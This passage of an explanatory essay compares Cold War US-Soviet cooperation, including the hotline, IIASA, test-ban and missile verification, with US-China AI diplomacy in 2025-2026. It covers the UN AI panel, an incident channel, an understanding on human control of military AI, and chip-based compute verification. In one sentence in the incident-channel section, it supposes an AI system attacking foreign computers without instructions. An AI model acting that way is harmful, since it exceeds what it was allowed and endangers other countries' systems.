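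Neither side meant to share military research, but it was hard to say which research was military. In 1981 the Reagan administration set up a committee to screen visa applications from Soviet scientists. It denied or delayed visas for conferences on robotics, cryptography and even fusion, which the two countries had been open about in 1958.

The hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive and Khrushchev broadcast one over the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to link Washington and Moscow by teleprinter. They preferred writing to speech because it left less room for misunderstanding and more time to think. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Johnson used the line to explain that American planes were flying to help a damaged US ship, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an attack.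 The agreement did not require either leader to send or answer messages, and it did not limit weapons.

In October 1972, scientific organisations from 12 countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. McGeorge Bundy led the early negotiations for the United States. Researchers from both blocs worked there on energy, water and pollution, and European governments later used the institute's computer model of acid rain to negotiate limits on sulphur. The founders excluded military research. They also made academies the members instead of governments, which avoided a dispute over whether to recognise East Germany. The Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership in 1982, but an American academy took over the membership with private money.

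### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from the same country, and the first group includes two Americans and two Chinese. They review existing research and publish a yearly report, but they may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss what to do. Neither body deals with military AI, because governments again left weapons out to make agreement easier.

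According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each a voice. Beijing makes similar claims about its own organisation, WAICO, but the United States has not joined it.

The United States has become more hostile to UN work on AI. In 2024 it and China each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. But in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel. Only Paraguay also voted against, while 117 governments, including China's, voted in favour. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, explained the American position in September. He supported talks on AI but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US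 and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, not to govern AI.

This reverses the roles of the early Cold War, when the United States proposed most of the global nuclear bodies and the Soviet Union suspected a trap. In 1946 Washington could count on a majority in the UN, and Moscow needed its veto. Now Washington expects to lose votes. It also has more to lose from common rules, because American companies make the most advanced models.

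TNW calls the UN bodies a neutral venue "in theory". The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and produced no binding rules. That was to be expected, since the resolution that created it called only for a summary by its two co-chairs. Four months later, Guterres was still asking governments to agree on basic standards for the most advanced models and common ways to test them.

UN chief António Guterres asked governments on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. Governments could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express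 Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Others at the summit had different priorities, such as shared pools of AI chips for poorer countries.

Guterres's proposal is far more modest than the Baruch Plan, since it would not put AI under international ownership. But a year is still very little time to set it up. The IAEA took three and a half years to get from Eisenhower's speech to its opening, and by then both superpowers supported it. The United States does not support the kind of body Guterres wants, and a framework without the country that makes the leading models would cover little of the danger.

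France tried a smaller group. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents, but sets no deadlines. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. The companies' signatures are more interesting, because they had no Cold War equivalent. As Fujimoto and Benz point out, governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are leading the development of AI. If OpenAI keeps its promise, that could therefore matter even if the American government does not sign.

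### What Washington and Beijing have written down

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. According to Asia Times, Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was planning its own talks. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials then met in New York before Xi's September state visit and discussed early warnings of AI threats.

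The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) are the two governments' separate summaries of the visit. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by the end of November, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said that both sides would use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list still calls the technology AI.

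Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on renting chips took effect. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting mentions neither military AI nor a session of the new dialogue. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but presents this as his own view. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions.

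| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments' written summaries, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written summaries, September |
| A future memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries | China's written summary, September |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | The White House's written summary, September |
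| Human control of AI in general | Xi's remarks in Xinhua's report, November |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview, November |

Bessent also described the military understanding in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first version would apply to a drone choosing a target, but the second might not if a commander had already approved the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

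Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on things that their officials leave out of a summary. But these two governments have a record of describing the same meeting differently. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared their accounts of the May 2026 summit and found that they meant different things by "stability". A narrower promise from 2024 has better support, because both governments wrote that Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

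The incident channel is in writing, but neither side has said what it is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that people have likened it to the Cold War's "red telephone", and that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The original hotline was just as open-ended. In 1971 the superpowers added an agreement that required each to notify the other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI version would also need to specify which incidents require notice, which might include an AI system attacking foreign computers without instructions or the theft of a model that can help people make biological weapons.

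A channel is also useless if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel faces a further problem because a company will often be the first to know of an incident and may not want to tell its own government, let alone a foreign one.

### Shared forums are no argument against the analogy

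The United States and China can hold these talks and still be in a cold war, because rivals need an emergency line more than friends do. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated during their cold war. They signed their exchange agreement a few months after Sputnik and founded IIASA while American troops were still fighting in Vietnam.

An American or Chinese withdrawal from these forums would count against the analogy only if it lasted. The Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council for more than six months in 1950 and so missed the chance to veto the UN's defence of South Korea. The American vote against the panel was milder, since the United States is still in the UN and two Americans serve on the panel.

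The United States does its more serious work on AI supply chains in Pax Silica, which doesn't include China. This too has a Cold War precedent. Western governments coordinated their embargo in CoCom while talking to Moscow elsewhere. Russia's obstruction inside CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has since shown that they had good reason to keep Moscow out of CoCom.

Scientific exchange fits the comparison less well. The United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement in December 2024, but Washington limited the new version to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. These written terms are more restrictive than American policy towards Soviet scientists in the early 1970s. Even so, American and Chinese AI researchers read one another's papers, use one another's models and often work for the same companies, which Soviet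 and American computer scientists could not do. The American and Soviet governments had to arrange exchanges in 1958 because there was so little other contact.

### Do talks lead to arms control?

The opposite inference is that the AI talks will lead to limits on AI, because Cold War talks led to limits on nuclear weapons. There is some evidence that contact between scientists helped. In summer 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on how a network of monitoring stations could detect nuclear tests. Their governments began negotiating a test ban that autumn and signed a partial one in 1963. Brookings argues more generally that scientific collaboration gave the superpowers a technical basis for trusting arms control.

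But other things also changed. The Cuban crisis frightened both leaders. The Soviet Union caught up in long-range missiles by about 1970, so it no longer had to fear that a freeze would leave it permanently behind. Satellites made cheating easier to detect. The talks may have been necessary for the treaties, but they were not sufficient, since the superpowers had belonged to the IAEA for 15 years before they limited their own missiles.

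It is also unclear how the two countries' relative strength affects the chances of a deal on AI. Brookings notes that the United States mostly cooperated with Soviet scientists from a position of strength, and that it has less of an advantage over China. The smaller lead might make Washington more cautious about sharing anything, but it might also make Beijing more willing to accept limits, if China thinks it is nearly level. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators already see Washington's interest in talks as a sign that it fears losing.

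Arms control can also end. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, while both countries remained members of the UN and the IAEA.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. For now they point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk by making each side's behaviour easier to understand, without limiting what either may have. The hotline was one such measure, and the AI dialogue and incident channel would be too if the two governments used them to exchange real information.

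### Counting missiles and counting chips

The superpowers agreed to limits they could verify. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

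The first agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, worked in a similar way. It froze the number of launchers, such as underground silos and submarine tubes, because these were large, took a long time to build and showed up in satellite photographs. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them, and a joint commission dealt with suspicious cases. But satellite photographs could not show how many warheads were inside a missile, so the agreement did not limit warheads. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing.

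Inspectors on the ground could make finer distinctions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They argue that nuclear verification generally depends on physical measurements like this, which any trained expert can repeat, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can examine a model's internals, but their methods cannot yet prove to everyone's satisfaction what it will do.

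A data centre is the closest thing AI has to a missile silo. A large one uses as much electricity as a city and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. American export controls already measure chips by total processing performance, which provides a unit for counting what is inside. A treaty could limit how much processing performance each country may use to train a single model.

Satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing, though. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed that chips keep occasional records of the models they train. Inspectors would check the records on a random sample of chips against the training that the owner had declared. The sample could be fairly small. If 1 per cent of a country's declared chips held traces of a forbidden project, the chance that a random sample of 300 would include none of them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about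 5 per cent.

This would work only for chips that inspectors know about. Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China, so inspectors there would not know how many to look for. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, so any limit on computing power would constrain them less over time. Unlike a missile silo, a data centre can have civilian uses. One that trains a targeting system may also run a hospital's software, so governments that limited computing power would be limiting much of their own economy.

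The understanding that Bessent described would be even harder to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that does not, and its owner could switch between the two with a software update. Even an honest government might meet the requirement with an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day without really examining them.

Governments can make agreements they cannot verify, but one Cold War example is discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, partly because the same laboratories can make vaccines and weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biological research was dual-use and easy to hide, so it may be a better guide to AI than missiles are. A limit on large AI training projects looks possible to verify if both countries let inspectors in, but a ban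 on particular military uses does not, at least with present methods.

### How long each kind of agreement took

The table counts from 1947 for the Cold War and from October 2022, when the American chip controls began, for AI.

| Kind of agreement | Cold War | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A global body that includes both rivals | IAEA, 1957 (10 years) | UN panel and dialogue, 2025 (3 years) |
| Government-backed scientific exchange | 1958 (11 years) | None that covers AI |
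| An emergency channel | 1963 (16 years) | Announced in 2026 (4 years) |
| A joint research institute | IIASA, 1972 (25 years) | None |
| Limits on numbers of long-range weapons | 1972 (25 years) | None |
| Inspectors at missile sites | 1987 treaty (40 years) | None |

The United States and China have moved much faster on the first and third of these. This partly reflects the choice of starting date, since people were already writing about an "AI Cold War" in 2018, and counting from then would add four years to each AI figure. The two countries also had less to build because they already had embassies, regular summits and decades of shared membership in the UN, whereas the Soviet Union was largely cut off from the West in Stalin's last years. They could also draw on the history of the Cold War, so they did not need a crisis like the one over Cuba to think of a hotline.

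But these are also the least demanding agreements, since neither requires a government to give up a weapon, admit an inspector or even share a particular piece of information. The Cold War agreements that did require such things came after 25 years or more, and they needed satellites that did not exist in 1947. AI's counterpart to those satellites might arrive sooner or not at all, so the Cold War timeline is a poor basis for predicting when the United States and China might limit AI.
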